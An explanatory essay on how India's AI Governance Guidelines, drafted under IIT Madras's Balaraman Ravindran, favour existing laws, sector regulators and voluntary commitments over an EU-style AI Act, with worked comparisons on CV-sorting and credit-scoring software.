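# Balaraman Ravindran's case for governing AI in India without an EU-style AI law

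## Who Ravindran is, and the two approaches to AI regulation

Balaraman Ravindran is a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras (IIT Madras) in Chennai. He chaired the committee that drafted the India AI Governance Guidelines, which India's IT ministry (MeitY) published as recommendations in November 2025. He argues that India should not, for now, pass a general AI law like the European Union's AI Act. Instead, he thinks it should rely on existing laws, the regulators of each field, safeguards that companies promise to adopt, and software that enforces or records compliance.

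A horizontal AI law, like the EU's, sets rules for AI in every sector. Sectoral regulation leaves the rules to each field's existing regulator, such as the central bank for lending. Supporters of both call their approach risk-based, meaning that duties grow with the harm a use of AI could do, so the term doesn't distinguish the two.

### An engineer on many committees

Ravindran works on reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives rewards and learns which actions bring the most reward. He did his doctorate at the University of Massachusetts, Amherst, under Andrew Barto, one of the founders of the field, and joined IIT Madras in February 2004. IIT Madras' *Complete Profile* highlights an idea he introduced in 2001. Researchers usually describe a learning problem as a set of states, the actions available in each, the odds of moving between states, and the rewards. Ravindran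 worked out when one such problem maps onto a smaller one that preserves the odds and rewards, so that a solution to the smaller problem also solves the larger one. For example, a robot that has learned to find its way out of a room should not have to relearn the task in a mirror image of that room. When the Indian outlet FactorDaily asked him, for its profile *Wizard of AI*, whether he minded being known as India's foremost AI expert, he answered: "That I agree, because I am the only one." He added that he was half joking.

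He is the founding head of three bodies at the institute: the Robert Bosch Centre for Data Science and AI, the Centre for Responsible AI (CeRAI), and the Wadhwani School of Data Science and AI. CeRAI, the most relevant here, opened in April 2023 to research ethical AI and draw up sector-by-sector recommendations for policymakers. In the launch announcement from IIT Madras (2023), Ravindran called for research into "assurance and risk models for AI systems in different sectors". He was discussing research rather than legislation and made no comparison with Europe, but he was already dividing the problem by sector.

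His committee work, which began well before ChatGPT, may have encouraged the habit. IIT Madras' *Professor Balaraman Ravindran* lists him as a member of a technology committee of the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), the stock market regulator, from 2017 to 2023. SeedToScale's *Balaraman Ravindran* says he co-chaired the committee that suggested rules for AI in India's financial markets, which may or may not be the same body. In 2019 and 2020 he chaired a national task force on AI and cybersecurity for the government's Principal Scientific Adviser. According to IIT Madras' *Advisory Activities*, the task force aimed to make India self-reliant in AI-based security tools and in building secure AI systems, and it produced a report on the research and skills this would take.

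Ravindran later took up general questions of regulation. In 2023 he joined the Principal Scientific Adviser's advisory group on an AI regulatory framework specific to India, and that November MeitY set up a sub-committee, which he chaired, to look for gaps in the existing rules. In 2024 he became India's official representative on the expert panel that advised on the UK-led scientific report on advanced AI safety. From January to July 2025 he served on a committee of the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), the central bank, on responsible AI in finance, chaired by Pushpak Bhattacharyya of IIT Bombay.

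Ravindran was also familiar with European thinking. He was a member of an Indo-EU task force on AI in 2022 and 2023. In late 2024 he joined a MeitY committee on deepfakes. A court had ordered the government to appoint the committee's members and had told the committee to consider the laws of other regions, including the EU's.

### Who pays for CeRAI

At least some of CeRAI's money comes from companies with an interest in how governments regulate AI. Google gave US$1 million and became the first "platinum consortium member". The telecoms equipment maker Ericsson (2023) signed up at the same level for five years. Roche Diagnostics, which develops digital health products, joined one tier below in February 2025, according to BioSpectrum India's *IIT Madras’ Centre for Responsible AI teams up with Roche Diagnostics* (2025), which doesn't give a sum. It is unclear what share of the centre's budget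 these companies cover. Ravindran himself has received research gifts from Yahoo! and the chip-equipment firm KLA Tencor, and faculty awards from Google, Amazon, Intel and others. He has also sat on the advisory boards of several AI and data startups, which light regulation is supposed to help.

The funders broadly want what his committee recommended. Mohanty and Sahu (2024), in *India's Advance on AI Regulation*, drew on seventeen anonymous interviews and a longer series of discussions with officials, companies, lawyers and scholars. None of the industry representatives they spoke to supported a standalone AI law, and Google had publicly asked India for a "risk-based and proportionate" approach built around particular uses. But most of the activists and academics they consulted also opposed a comprehensive law for the time being, and some of those activists openly distrusted the industry's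 lobbying for self-regulation. Since the view was common among people without Google's money, the funding does not explain it very well, though it is a reason to check the arguments about startups with some care.

CeRAI is about as close to the government as it is to industry. A minister inaugurated the centre. Abhishek Singh spoke at its first workshop as head of the state-owned Digital India Corporation, and later served with Ravindran on the RBI committee as a senior MeitY official.

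### The European model: one law for every sector

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. The EU amended it in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which describes the Act as "horizontal rules for AI systems". The Act sorts uses of AI by risk and sets duties for each level, with a separate chapter for general-purpose models.

The top level consists of banned practices. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists nine, including social scoring, indiscriminate scraping of the internet or CCTV footage to build facial recognition databases, and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. Eight of the bans have applied since February 2025. The ninth, which covers "nudification" apps and other systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, took effect at the start of December 2026.

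The next class, high-risk systems, accounts for most of the compliance work. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component in a regulated product, as in robot-assisted surgery, or if it has a use on a list of sensitive ones, such as sorting CVs, scoring exams or rating a borrower's credit. The 2026 amendments narrowed the first category, so an AI feature that only adds convenience or improves performance no longer counts as a safety component. The duties for high-risk systems are the part of the Act that critics most often have in mind when they talk about its burden, but they do not apply yet. According to *AI Act* (2025), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service updated in October 2026, they apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

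Suppose a company wants to sell CV-sorting software in the EU once those duties apply. It has to do the following before the first sale:

- Run a risk management system. The company identifies the foreseeable harms (the software ranks women lower, say), tests for them, reduces them, and keeps repeating the exercise for as long as the product is in use.
- Control its data. The training and test data have to be relevant and reasonably representative of the people the software will judge, and the company has to examine them for bias.
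- Write technical documentation that lets an authority check compliance, and build in automatic logs.
- Give the employer usable instructions, and design the system so that a person can understand its output, overrule it or switch it off.
- Reach a suitable level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.
- Pass a conformity assessment, the formal check that the system meets all these requirements.

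Most of this list follows Articles 9 to 15, whose headings appear at artificialintelligenceact.eu. The last item is easier than it sounds for a maker of CV software, which carries out the assessment itself and signs a declaration. An outside body is needed mainly for some biometric systems and for products that already need one. Companies can also follow harmonised standards, which are technical norms that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Authorities then presume that the company complies with the matching requirements, but most of these standards were still in preparation in October 2026.

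*The EU AI Act* (2024), by the law firm Orrick, lists maximum fines of €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover for a banned practice, €15 million or 3% for a breach of most other duties, and €7.5 million or 1% for giving the authorities false information. The limit is the higher of the two amounts for large companies, but the lower one for small and medium-sized firms, according to the summary in INNOQ's *Article 99*. A group with €2 billion in turnover that used a banned system could be fined up to €140 million. A startup with €2 million in turnover that neglected its high-risk duties could be fined up to €60,000. That could still hurt a young company, but the cost of doing the paperwork may well be the bigger worry.

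The level below high-risk sets transparency duties for chatbots, text and image generators, and deepfake tools. Providers must tell people they are dealing with a machine and mark synthetic content so that software can detect it. These duties have applied since 2 August 2026, though generators already on the market had until 2 December to add the marking. Spam filters and most other everyday software are in the lowest class, which carries no new duties of its own.

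A general-purpose model, such as those behind ChatGPT or Gemini, can have thousands of uses, so it does not fit a scheme that regulates AI by use. The Act therefore places duties on the model's developer. Since August 2025, developers have had to document their models, give information to the companies that build on them, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the content used for training. Developers of the most powerful models have further duties, including testing for safety and reporting serious incidents.

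The EU's AI Act covers any provider that places an AI system on the EU market, wherever the company is based, as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. An Indian startup with customers in Germany therefore has to comply whatever the Indian government decides. In *EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, the Indian lawyers Bharti and Singh expected the cost of complying to fall most heavily on medium-sized IT companies. If India doesn't copy the Act, Indian firms avoid additional duties at home, but this helps exporters less than companies that sell only in India.

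### The Indian model: existing laws and sector regulators

The two models start from different views of how well existing law handles AI. The Commission holds that existing legislation gives some protection, but not enough. Its main example is a job applicant rejected by an AI system, who cannot tell whether the decision was unfair because nobody can easily find out why the system made it. The Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), the Indian government's summary of the committee's work, says that current laws can deal with many of the risks, but that there is an "urgent need" to review them for gaps.

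The Information Technology Act of 2000 covers cyber offences, such as identity theft and the publication of obscene material, and the liability of online platforms. A platform is not liable for other people's content if it follows certain rules of care, which include handling complaints and taking down unlawful material. Rules added in 2026 deal with deepfakes and other AI-generated content. The Act's weak point is that its categories don't clearly cover chatbots. It distinguishes "intermediaries", which carry what others write, from "publishers", but a chatbot composes its own answers from a user's prompt. One lawyer told Mohanty and Sahu that the old definitions "are being stretched too thin".

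The Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 governs how organisations collect and use personal data. They generally need the person's consent or another ground that the Act recognises, they have to keep the data secure, and a Data Protection Board can penalise them. The Act covers AI companies that train on personal data or use it to make decisions. But it does not apply to data that people have made public themselves, which excludes much of what developers scrape from the web. Although the Act is described as existing law, its main duties did not yet bind anyone when the committee's guidelines appeared in November 2025. The government issued the detailed rules later that month and gave companies eighteen months to meet most of them.

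Consumer law, chiefly the Consumer Protection Act of 2019, protects people who buy something. It offers remedies for defective products, poor service and misleading advertising, so it would apply to a company that oversold what its AI could do. The criminal code punishes cheating, forgery, extortion and defamation whatever tool the offender uses, so it covers a fraudster who clones a voice to empty a bank account. But it does little about a system that harms people when nobody intended it to.

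India also has regulators for particular sectors. The RBI supervises banks, other lenders and payment companies, SEBI regulates the securities markets, and the Insurance Regulatory and Development Authority oversees insurers. The Telecom Regulatory Authority of India regulates tariffs and service quality and advises the government, which issues telecom licences. Health has no single regulator. The Central Drugs Standard Control Organisation licenses medical devices, including software that qualifies as one, but not hospital scheduling or billing systems. These bodies can make binding rules for the firms they supervise and enforce general norms on technology and risk. They had moved slowly on AI, and the Indian law firm JSA (2025) described the sector guidance issued so far as "non-binding and advisory".

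Credit scoring, which is on the EU's high-risk list, shows the difference between the two approaches. In India it falls to the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), which knows the lenders, can inspect them, and asked a committee that included Ravindran to propose compliance requirements for their use of AI. But the RBI regulates the lender, and it reaches the company that wrote the scoring software mostly through the lender's contracts, whereas the EU places duties on that company directly. Even so, a specialist regulator may well write better rules for credit than a general AI law could provide.

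Existing Indian law does not clearly cover CV-sorting software. India has no regulator for private recruitment and no general law against discrimination by private employers, only narrower statutes on grounds such as sex and disability. Consumer law is of little use to rejected applicants because they haven't bought anything, and without evidence of intent there is probably no crime. Data protection law gives applicants some control over their personal information, but no right to learn why the software ranked someone else higher.

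## 2023 to October 2025: how the argument against a single AI law took shape

Between 2023 and October 2025, Ravindran often discussed how India should regulate AI, but he said little about why it shouldn't use a single law. He asked for rules suited to each field and, later, for voluntary commitments. Officials, other experts and the committees he sat on made most of the explicit arguments against a single law. His articles for BusinessLine, The Week and Shaastra, an IIT Madras magazine, do not mention the EU AI Act.

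### Performance guarantees, field by field

In March 2023 the news site Scroll published Nair's (2023) interview with Ravindran, *How could AI be regulated without hobbling innovation?*, which covered AI, its ethical use and the need for regulation. His committee later tried to answer the question in the headline, though the wording is Scroll's.

Ravindran (2023) was more specific that December in *The next (r)evolution. Managing human-allied Artificial Intelligence*, which called for regulations "to mandate performance guarantees in each application domain". His example was a medical scan. If the designer says the system is right 93 times out of 100, that figure alone doesn't show whether it misses the illness in seven patients or sometimes reports a disease because the X-ray was damaged. The people who rely on the scan often don't know what the figure means. He also wanted insurance for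 AI systems, since researchers cannot guard against every failure.

This proposal went beyond light-touch regulation because a mandatory guarantee is a binding rule, similar to the accuracy requirement that the EU Act sets for high-risk systems. Ravindran wanted separate guarantees for each field, but he did not say whether Parliament or the sector regulators should write them.

The article's only reference to European law is favourable. He described the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, as the first comprehensive framework for the use of data, and said India's new data protection act had the same aim. He was warier about fairness, writing that "one cannot blindly adopt the West-centric views on it". India has its own forms of discrimination, including by caste and region, which is a good reason to test AI systems differently there. But that reason applies whether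 the duty to test comes from one statute or several regulators.

Meanwhile, the government's position on regulating AI kept changing. In April 2023 it told Parliament that it was not considering a law on AI. Around the same time, MeitY published a blueprint for a new Digital India Act that mentioned regulating "high-risk AI systems", as Mohanty and Sahu recount in a Carnegie Endowment study (2024). By early March 2024, the ministry had issued an advisory, effective immediately, telling companies to get its permission before releasing under-tested or unreliable models to the public. After wide criticism, the ministry revised the advisory that same month and exempted startups, according to an account of an industry round table published on Mondaq, a legal commentary site.

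In August 2024, Ravindran wrote his next article, *AI is going to make our jobs easy*, for The Week. He compares AI to nuclear technology, which also brings both benefits and misuse, and asks for "nuanced regulatory structures that permit innovation to thrive while minimising the ill-effects". This position was still so general that almost anyone in the debate could have agreed with it, including the drafters of the EU Act. He also thought that expectations of AI had run ahead of the technology and would come down within a few years. So far they haven't, and models have improved very quickly since.

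### The January 2025 report

The sub-committee that Ravindran had chaired since November 2023 published its report for consultation in early January 2025. Comments were due by 27 January (Hindustan Times, 2025). The ministry then extended the deadline by a month, and more than 2,500 responses came in.

The sub-committee examined whether existing law could reach the harms it was considering and mostly concluded that it could. For deepfakes it pointed to the Information Technology Act, the penal code and the child protection statute, with watermarking as a technical aid. It was less sure about copyright, where it thought rights holders might need new protection from companies that train models on their work. A brief for members of a US-India business forum, USISPF (2025), described the general theme as light-touch regulation, on the grounds that regulation carries costs.

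The sub-committee also had to choose between entity-based regulation, which licenses or authorises companies, and activity-based regulation, which sets rules for what an AI system does in a given field, whoever made it. Sridhar (2025), in *India’s AI Governance Guidelines Report*, notes that the sub-committee preferred to start with activity-based rules because they were better suited to reducing harm. This was close to what Ravindran had asked for in BusinessLine, though without the mandatory guarantees.

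But the sub-committee warned against a fragmented approach in which each regulator acted alone. It proposed an inter-ministerial committee to coordinate AI policy and a technical secretariat at MeitY to advise the committee, run a database of AI incidents and persuade companies to make voluntary commitments on transparency. The sub-committee advised against giving either body a statutory basis at that stage, so neither would have had legal powers of its own.

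Readers disagreed about how far the report ruled out new law. Rahul Matthan, a technology lawyer, took it to mean that India needed no AI-specific legislation, which pleased him. Sridhar found it unclear whether the sub-committee wanted a statute. The Internet Governance Project, a research group, thought the sub-committee was calling for more state intervention, possibly including new laws. The sub-committee was clearly willing to see some new legislation, since it recommended forming a sub-group to suggest measures for the proposed Digital India Act, but it didn't propose a general AI act.

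### Matthan's objection

Matthan liked the recommendations but not the reasoning behind them. In Mint's *The Report on AI Regulation*, he objected that the sub-committee had borrowed too many principles from the Global North. He argued that a rich country uses AI to make a well-functioning society somewhat more efficient, and can give up some of the benefits if the risks look too high. In India, AI may be the only quick way to bring services to people who have been left out. "For us, AI is not a luxury. It is a necessity," he wrote, concluding that India should accept more risk than the Global North does. He feared that Indian AI companies would find it very hard to innovate if officials enforced the rules with a Western focus on risk.

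The people who stand to gain the most from AI may also be the easiest to harm, which is a problem for this argument. A villager without a doctor could gain a lot from a diagnostic app, but is badly placed to notice that it's wrong or get a second opinion. The Centre for Internet & Society, an Indian research organisation, made a related point in its response to the consultation, citing a blockchain land records programme in Andhra Pradesh that had weakened local institutions and excluded marginalised people. So the need for AI is a reason to move fast on useful applications, but not obviously a reason to tolerate more errors in them.

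Matthan's other objection, to the report's reliance on techno-legal tools, is harder to dismiss because he supports such tools and has written a book about them. The sub-committee had suggested giving every participant in the AI ecosystem a unique, unchangeable identity and tracking their activities with MeitY's "consent artefact", the protocol at the centre of India's system for sharing personal data with the owner's permission. Officials could then trace who was responsible when an AI system harmed someone. Matthan wrote that the idea "makes my skin crawl". He explained that the intermediaries that handle consent can't establish permanent identities or see the data they transmit. To do the job, they would have to become a surveillance system, even though they were designed specifically to protect privacy.

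Other respondents doubted the tools for different reasons. The Internet Governance Project thought watermarks, labels and fact-checking software might not be enough to deal with bias or gaps in accountability. The Centre for Internet & Society questioned whether Indian datasets were good enough for techno-legal regulation on this scale. It also pointed out that an incident database records harm after the fact, and asked for risk assessments before deployment, which the EU Act requires for high-risk systems.

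### Can companies regulate themselves?

The January report's voluntary commitments most needed explaining, since it was unclear why companies would keep them. Amlan Mohanty, a lawyer and associate research fellow at CeRAI, tried to answer this in *Making AI Self-Regulation Work*, which drew on more than a dozen anonymous interviews. According to CeRAI's *Making AI Self-Regulation Work in India*, Ravindran commented on a draft and spoke at the launch in April 2025. The views are Mohanty's own, however. Mohanty used to lead public policy for Google in India and disclosed that he consults for organisations that could benefit from his findings.

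Mohanty thinks self-regulation has to be voluntary and unenforceable in court. Breaking a commitment may damage a company's reputation or get it expelled from an industry body, but it cannot lead to a fine or prosecution. He thinks self-regulation will fail without incentives. The government could require companies to sign up before they bid for public contracts, receive grants from the IndiaAI Mission (the state's AI programme) or enter a regulatory sandbox, where they can test products under supervision with some duties relaxed. These incentives would probably work, but they would make the commitments less voluntary, because a startup whose main customer is the state would have little choice but to sign up.

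His interviewees disagreed about whether self-regulation should cover high-risk uses of AI. Some wanted it only for low-risk uses, because mistakes there do less damage and companies can work out good practice before anyone relies on it for something serious. Others wanted to extend it to high-risk uses. They said that existing company practices already cover low-risk uses and that companies have more reputation to lose when the stakes are high. Regulators could also watch how the voluntary efforts went before deciding whether binding rules were necessary.

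Mohanty found that opinion leaned towards starting with low-risk uses and expanding gradually. Companies generally thought that voluntary measures should come first and that high-risk uses might need additional regulation. Civil society groups doubted that unenforceable promises would change harmful behaviour, and many wanted binding rules alongside voluntary measures from the start. Mohanty himself expected chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats to require binding rules. He saw no need yet to regulate for superintelligence, because he thought the risks were unclear and there was no tangible evidence of harm.

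The first camp has the better argument. If regulators learn about a medical AI system by watching a voluntary scheme, any failures harm patients in the meantime. Reputation is also a weak safeguard when people can't see the failure. A rejected borrower, for example, usually doesn't know that the scoring software was at fault. The World Bank likewise considers industry self-governance inappropriate for particularly risky uses in fields such as finance and health care. Even the Internet Governance Project, which is unenthusiastic about AI regulation, suggested treating diagnostic software much as the law treats prescription drugs.

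The alternative was a framework from the sector's own regulator, and India had gone furthest with it in finance. The Reserve Bank of India (RBI) committee on which Ravindran and Matthan sat published its report on FREE-AI, the Framework for Responsible and Ethical Enablement of Artificial Intelligence, in August 2025. According to the RBI, it has seven guiding principles, which the committee called sutras, and 26 recommendations. In *Free-AI*, Matthan (2025) was much happier with this report than with the one in January because it aimed to enable innovation as well as limit risk. The recommendations would not bind any bank unless the RBI turned them into rules.

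### Ravindran's position by October 2025

In May 2025 Ravindran and Krishnan Narayanan, who runs the research firm itihaasa, wrote a column for Shaastra called *AI models for India*. The column is mainly about how India should build its own models, but they also proposed a registry "to track and govern AI deployment across key sectors". They didn't say whether registration should be compulsory. They added that India's large informal workforce and uneven digital literacy raise problems that global AI policies do not fully address.

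Later in 2025, at an alumni event in Bengaluru, he told a reporter, "The one domain that is not that well covered (under regulation) is deep fakes." This is hard to reconcile with his sub-committee's January report, which suggested that existing laws and watermarking might be enough. He may have changed his mind, or thought the laws adequate as written but weak in practice. Srinivas Narayanan of OpenAI made a better-known remark at the same event, that the pace of change "should not prevent innovation", as ThePrint's *What’s stopping India from building its AI models?* shows.

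On 7 October, a month before the final guidelines, CeRAI held a conclave on AI governance. Ravindran said that AI technologies are varied and so "require a multi-pronged approach for effective governance", with voluntary commitments from service providers and the active participation of users and others, according to IIT Madras (2025). In this short statement, he no longer mentioned mandatory performance guarantees. V. Kamakoti, the institute's director, spoke of regulations that "will not kill the technology but prevent its misuse". Abhishek Singh of MeitY went further and said that the government was putting innovation first and regulating only the harm AI can cause, as reported in Dinamalar's *To encourage innovation, we chose to regulate only harm caused by AI* (2025). Singh's statement is much closer to an argument against a general AI law than Ravindran's.

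### Would an AI law hold back startups?

The economic case against an early AI law has three premises. Complying with a law has fixed costs, which burden small firms most. Rules written too early may target the wrong things. And adopting AI slowly hurts India more than it hurts a rich country.

At a summit in Hyderabad in September 2024, Arghya Sengupta, founder of the think tank Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy, said that India was not ready for AI regulations and that small innovators could be the most affected. *India Not Yet Ready for AI Regulations, Says Experts* (Kashyap, 2024) reports his remarks but gives no figures. The logic is sound, because a fixed amount of compliance work takes up a larger share of a small firm's time. If the testing and paperwork for one high-risk system take an engineer six months, whatever the size of the company, that is 5% of a year's work in a firm of ten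 people and 0.05% in a firm of a thousand.

The real cost is much less certain. The EU's high-risk duties don't apply yet, so any figure for their cost is a forecast that depends heavily on what the forecaster thinks companies already do. A startup that already tests its software and keeps good records would pay only for the extra work. Most startups would pay nothing under this part of the Act because their products aren't high-risk. For those that do make high-risk systems, the lower caps on fines would ease the burden, as would self-assessment where the Act allows it.

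It is also hard to tell how Indian startups see the matter. The round table described on Mondaq brought together 20 founders, investors, lawyers and advisers, but its organisers wanted to give the AI industry a platform, and the group was not a representative sample.

Even if the costs proved high, a law could exempt small firms or give them lighter duties, as MeitY did when it revised its advisory in 2024. But a five-person company can write software that scores millions of borrowers, so an exemption based on headcount would leave some serious risks uncovered. The alternatives to a single law cost money too. A startup that sells to banks, insurers and hospitals may have to satisfy a different authority for each, and some of the companies Mohanty interviewed complained of "commitment fatigue" from having too many voluntary schemes.

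The worry about premature rules has better evidence behind it. In *India Can Afford to Wait and Watch Before Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Mehra (2023) argued that a comprehensive law would probably go out of date quickly. India's 2024 advisory did not work as intended, and the EU has already had to amend its own Act. But the ministry had demanded immediate compliance with its advisory, and a law that went through Parliament would get more scrutiny. Waiting also has drawbacks. Kumar (2024), who wanted comprehensive AI regulation without delay, pointed out in *Regulation.ai@India* that India took nearly five years longer than the EU to produce a data protection law. By Ravindran's own account, the rules still didn't cover deepfakes well in 2025. On balance, the worry about premature rules is a better reason to write a narrow law that is easy to amend than to have no law.

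The claim about slow adoption is Matthan's, and India plausibly has more to gain from AI in health or education than a country with plenty of doctors and teachers. But this counts against an AI law only if the law would slow adoption. The RBI surveyed banks, other lenders and fintech firms for the FREE-AI report and found that only 20.8% were using or developing AI, according to the law firm Khaitan & Co (2025). India had no AI law at the time, so something else was holding most of them back. Ravindran told ThePrint that the biggest constraint on AI research in India was funding, and complained that a lab could use up its monthly allowance of computing time before a student had learned to build a good model. An AI law might still make things worse, but avoiding one would not provide the missing funding.

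Clear rules might even help some startups. A bank can't easily check credit-scoring software from an unknown company, so it will be tempted to choose a famous supplier. If both products have passed the same assessment, the newcomer has a better chance. Mohanty similarly argues that voluntary standards can help Indian firms enter foreign markets, though a buyer has more reason to trust an assessment if there is a penalty for faking it.

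Exporters have to meet the EU's requirements anyway, so an Indian law that accepted the same tests and documents would add little to their costs. If it had its own definitions and forms, they would have to do much of the work twice.

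## November 2025: the guidelines, compared with the EU AI Act

Ajay Kumar Sood, the Indian government's Principal Scientific Adviser, unveiled the guidelines on 5 November 2025 with Ravindran present, according to the Press Information Bureau (2025). MeitY had formed Ravindran's drafting committee, which included Matthan and Mohanty, in July. Ravindran said the committee had avoided the word "regulation" because "we don't want it to be viewed as something that throttles AI adoption", according to LexisNexis' *India’s new AI governance guidelines push hands-off approach* (2025).

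Ravindran's quoted remarks from the launch do not mention Europe. Mohanty made the comparison in Murali Krishnan's *India charts its own course on AI regulation* (2025), saying that the EU Act imposes strict obligations, whereas India favours self-regulation and gives developers more freedom. The committee gave the Act one entry in an annex on thirteen jurisdictions and did not argue for or against copying it.

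### Why the committee saw no need for a separate law

The committee wrote in the guidelines that existing laws can deal with many of the risks, so a separate AI law "is not needed given the current assessment of risks". This approach depends on the authorities enforcing those laws promptly and consistently. The committee also thought that India's main goal at this stage should be to use AI for growth, inclusion and competitiveness, which may explain why it set a high bar for new legislation.

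The committee's case is weakest in its assessment of risks. It also wrote that India needs to collect data on the harm AI does there, so it judged the risks before anyone had gathered much of the evidence. It may still be right, and by writing "at this stage" it left room to change its mind.

The committee adapted its seven principles from the RBI's FREE-AI report for use outside finance. The principles are trust, people first, innovation over restraint, fairness and equity, accountability, "understandable by design", and safety, resilience and sustainability. Matthan (2025) writes in *India's guidelines on AI governance will aid innovation* that the choice was unanimous. He had complained in January about principles borrowed from the Global North, and now welcomed a "pro-innovation tilt".

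The third principle is the most contentious. The committee wrote that governance should actively encourage adoption, and that innovators should act responsibly and try to maximise overall benefit while reducing potential harm. It concluded that "all other things being equal, responsible innovation should be prioritised over cautionary restraint."

Taken literally, this principle is only a tie-breaker. If two sets of rules protect borrowers equally well, a regulator should choose the one that allows more products. But a looser rule usually leads to more mistakes as well as more products, and the principle doesn't specify how many mistakes to accept.

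### Laws, regulators and voluntary commitments

The committee would keep existing laws and amend them where they fall short. For example, India bans tests that reveal the sex of a foetus, to prevent sex-selective abortion. AI that analyses radiology images could also reveal the sex, so the committee asked for a review of that law. It also wanted the Information Technology Act to define the duties of developers, deployers and users. It favoured a copyright exception that would let companies train AI on protected work, and noted that the EU already has one.

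Each sector's regulator would monitor harm, issue guidance and enforce the rules. The committee advised regulators to avoid licences and mandatory approvals unless necessary, and to choose the least burdensome measure that would work.

An AI Governance Group of ministries and regulators, chaired by the Principal Scientific Adviser, would coordinate policy and look for gaps in the law. A committee of experts in technology, law and security would brief it. The existing AI Safety Institute would test systems and draft standards. The regulators would keep the power to penalise companies.

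By April 2026 the government had created the coordinating body, called the AI Governance and Economic Group. Aryan (2026) reported in *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies* that officials expected the group to push for a unified legal framework for AI companies. The committee had pictured a body that would identify gaps and suggest amendments, with new laws only in the long term.

Companies would make voluntary commitments, such as following a technical standard or joining an industry pledge. The committee accepted that nobody could enforce these in court and proposed other kinds of pressure. Companies would publish their safety test results and certify their own compliance, and auditors or standards bodies would check the results. Competitors and civil society groups would report violations, and parliamentary committees could question companies about their promises. Companies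 that took part could get access to regulatory sandboxes, government-backed ratings and technical help. Regulators could later turn some commitments into binding rules.

The committee also proposed a national database of AI incidents to learn what goes wrong, how often and why. It would draw on smaller databases that regulators or other authorised bodies would run in a common format. Companies could report their own failures confidentially and without the threat of penalties.

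### How DEPA builds consent into software

The committee's main example of a techno-legal tool is the Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture (DEPA), which India first used in finance. Suppose that Meena, who runs a small shop, applies for a loan and the lender wants to see her bank statements. The process works roughly like this:

1. The lender sends a request to a consent manager, a licensed go-between, stating which records it wants, for what purpose and for how long.
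2. Meena approves or refuses the request on her phone.
3. If she approves, the consent manager issues a token, which is a digitally signed record of what she agreed to.
4. Her bank checks the token and sends only the records it covers. They travel in encrypted form, so the consent manager can pass them on but can't read them.
5. The system logs the exchange. Meena can withdraw her consent, which stops any further sharing.

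The lender cannot get the records through this system without a token, so the software enforces the legal requirement for consent. It has much less control over what the lender does with the records afterwards.

Training an AI model is harder to fit into this scheme because a developer may need the records of many thousands of people. MeitY launched a handbook on the problem in October 2026. It combines contractual permissions, controlled computing environments and privacy safeguards, according to Business Standard's *MeitY launches DEPA handbook to enable secure data sharing for AI training* (2026). A bank and a developer agree on what the developer may use the data for. The developer then trains the model inside the controlled environment and takes away the model but not the records. One possible safeguard is differential privacy, which adds random noise during training so that the model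 reveals very little about any one person.

Abrar (2026) wrote in *India's DEPA Framework* that the scheme should let startups train models on data from banks, hospitals and public agencies. If it works, it could help them a good deal, since new companies rarely have such data.

The committee acknowledged that privacy technology can make a model perform worse and that DEPA has little influence over what a model does after training. A developer could have valid permission for every record and still produce a model that treats shopkeepers unfairly. The committee therefore also called for bias audits and sector-specific rules on sensitive and high-risk uses.

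One committee member, Sharad Sharma, co-founded iSPIRT, the technology think tank that supported the handbook, according to Makhana Mornings' *MeitY launches handbook for controlled AI training* (2026). The committee did drop the January proposal to give everyone in the AI ecosystem a permanent identity, the proposal that had most alarmed Matthan.

### The firmer recommendations

Some of the recommendations go beyond voluntary promises. The committee asked the government to make grievance channels mandatory for people harmed by AI systems. It also wanted mandatory human oversight in sensitive sectors, especially for critical infrastructure. In high-speed trading, where people are too slow to intervene, it suggested automatic circuit breakers.

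The committee favoured a graded system of liability, in which a company's responsibility depends on its role, the level of risk and how much care it took. A developer that ignored a known flaw would presumably bear more responsibility than a lender that had tested the product properly. But the committee set no thresholds or penalties, and the government's Press Information Bureau still described the division of liability as not clear enough in a February 2026 summary.

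The guidelines were not binding when they came out. Jitin Prasada, the junior IT minister, later said that they "do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI systems", according to the news agency ANI. That overstates their force, because recommendations can't restrict such systems. A regulator could do so with binding rules of its own.

### Two meanings of "risk-based"

Prasada also called the Indian approach risk-based, which is how the Commission describes the EU's. EU lawmakers decided in advance which uses were risky. Credit scoring is one of them, so a company that sells a scoring system will have to meet the duties for high-risk systems even if its product has never harmed anyone.

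The Indian committee wanted officials to classify risks using reports of incidents, which would show what harms occur in India and why. Safeguards would follow from that classification. As a starting point, the committee listed six kinds of risk, from malicious use to loss of control, and named health and finance as sectors where high-risk applications may need additional safeguards.

The Indian method could avoid burdening harmless products, and it might reveal dangers that European lawmakers didn't think of. But some harms are much easier to report than others. The victim of a deepfake usually finds out about it, while a rejected borrower often doesn't know there is anything to report. A classification built on voluntary reports could therefore underrate the risks of credit scoring and hiring, which got much of the EU's attention.

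### A faulty credit score under both systems

Suppose a startup in Bengaluru trains a credit-scoring model mostly on data from salaried men and sells it to lenders. The model underrates women who run small shops, although they repay just as reliably. Lenders turn down thousands of these women, including one named Meena. The EU version of this example has to take place after 2 December 2027, when the AI Act's duties for credit scoring begin to apply.

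Before launch in the EU, the startup would have to take the same steps as the maker of CV-sorting software: manage risks, examine its data for bias, document the system and assess its own compliance. The data check matters most here because it should reveal how few women shopkeepers the training data contains. The lender would have its own duties, including assessing how the system could affect people's fundamental rights.

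In India, the startup has no general AI-specific duty before launch, though it has to handle personal data lawfully. Most of the responsibility falls on the lender. According to an annex to the November 2025 guidelines, the RBI's 2022 digital lending guidelines require transparency, consent and accountability in automated decisions. The committee expected the RBI's guidelines to cover disclosure and fairness audits for AI credit scoring as well. The FREE-AI report recommended that lenders oversee their AI vendors, but that was advice to the RBI and not yet a rule.

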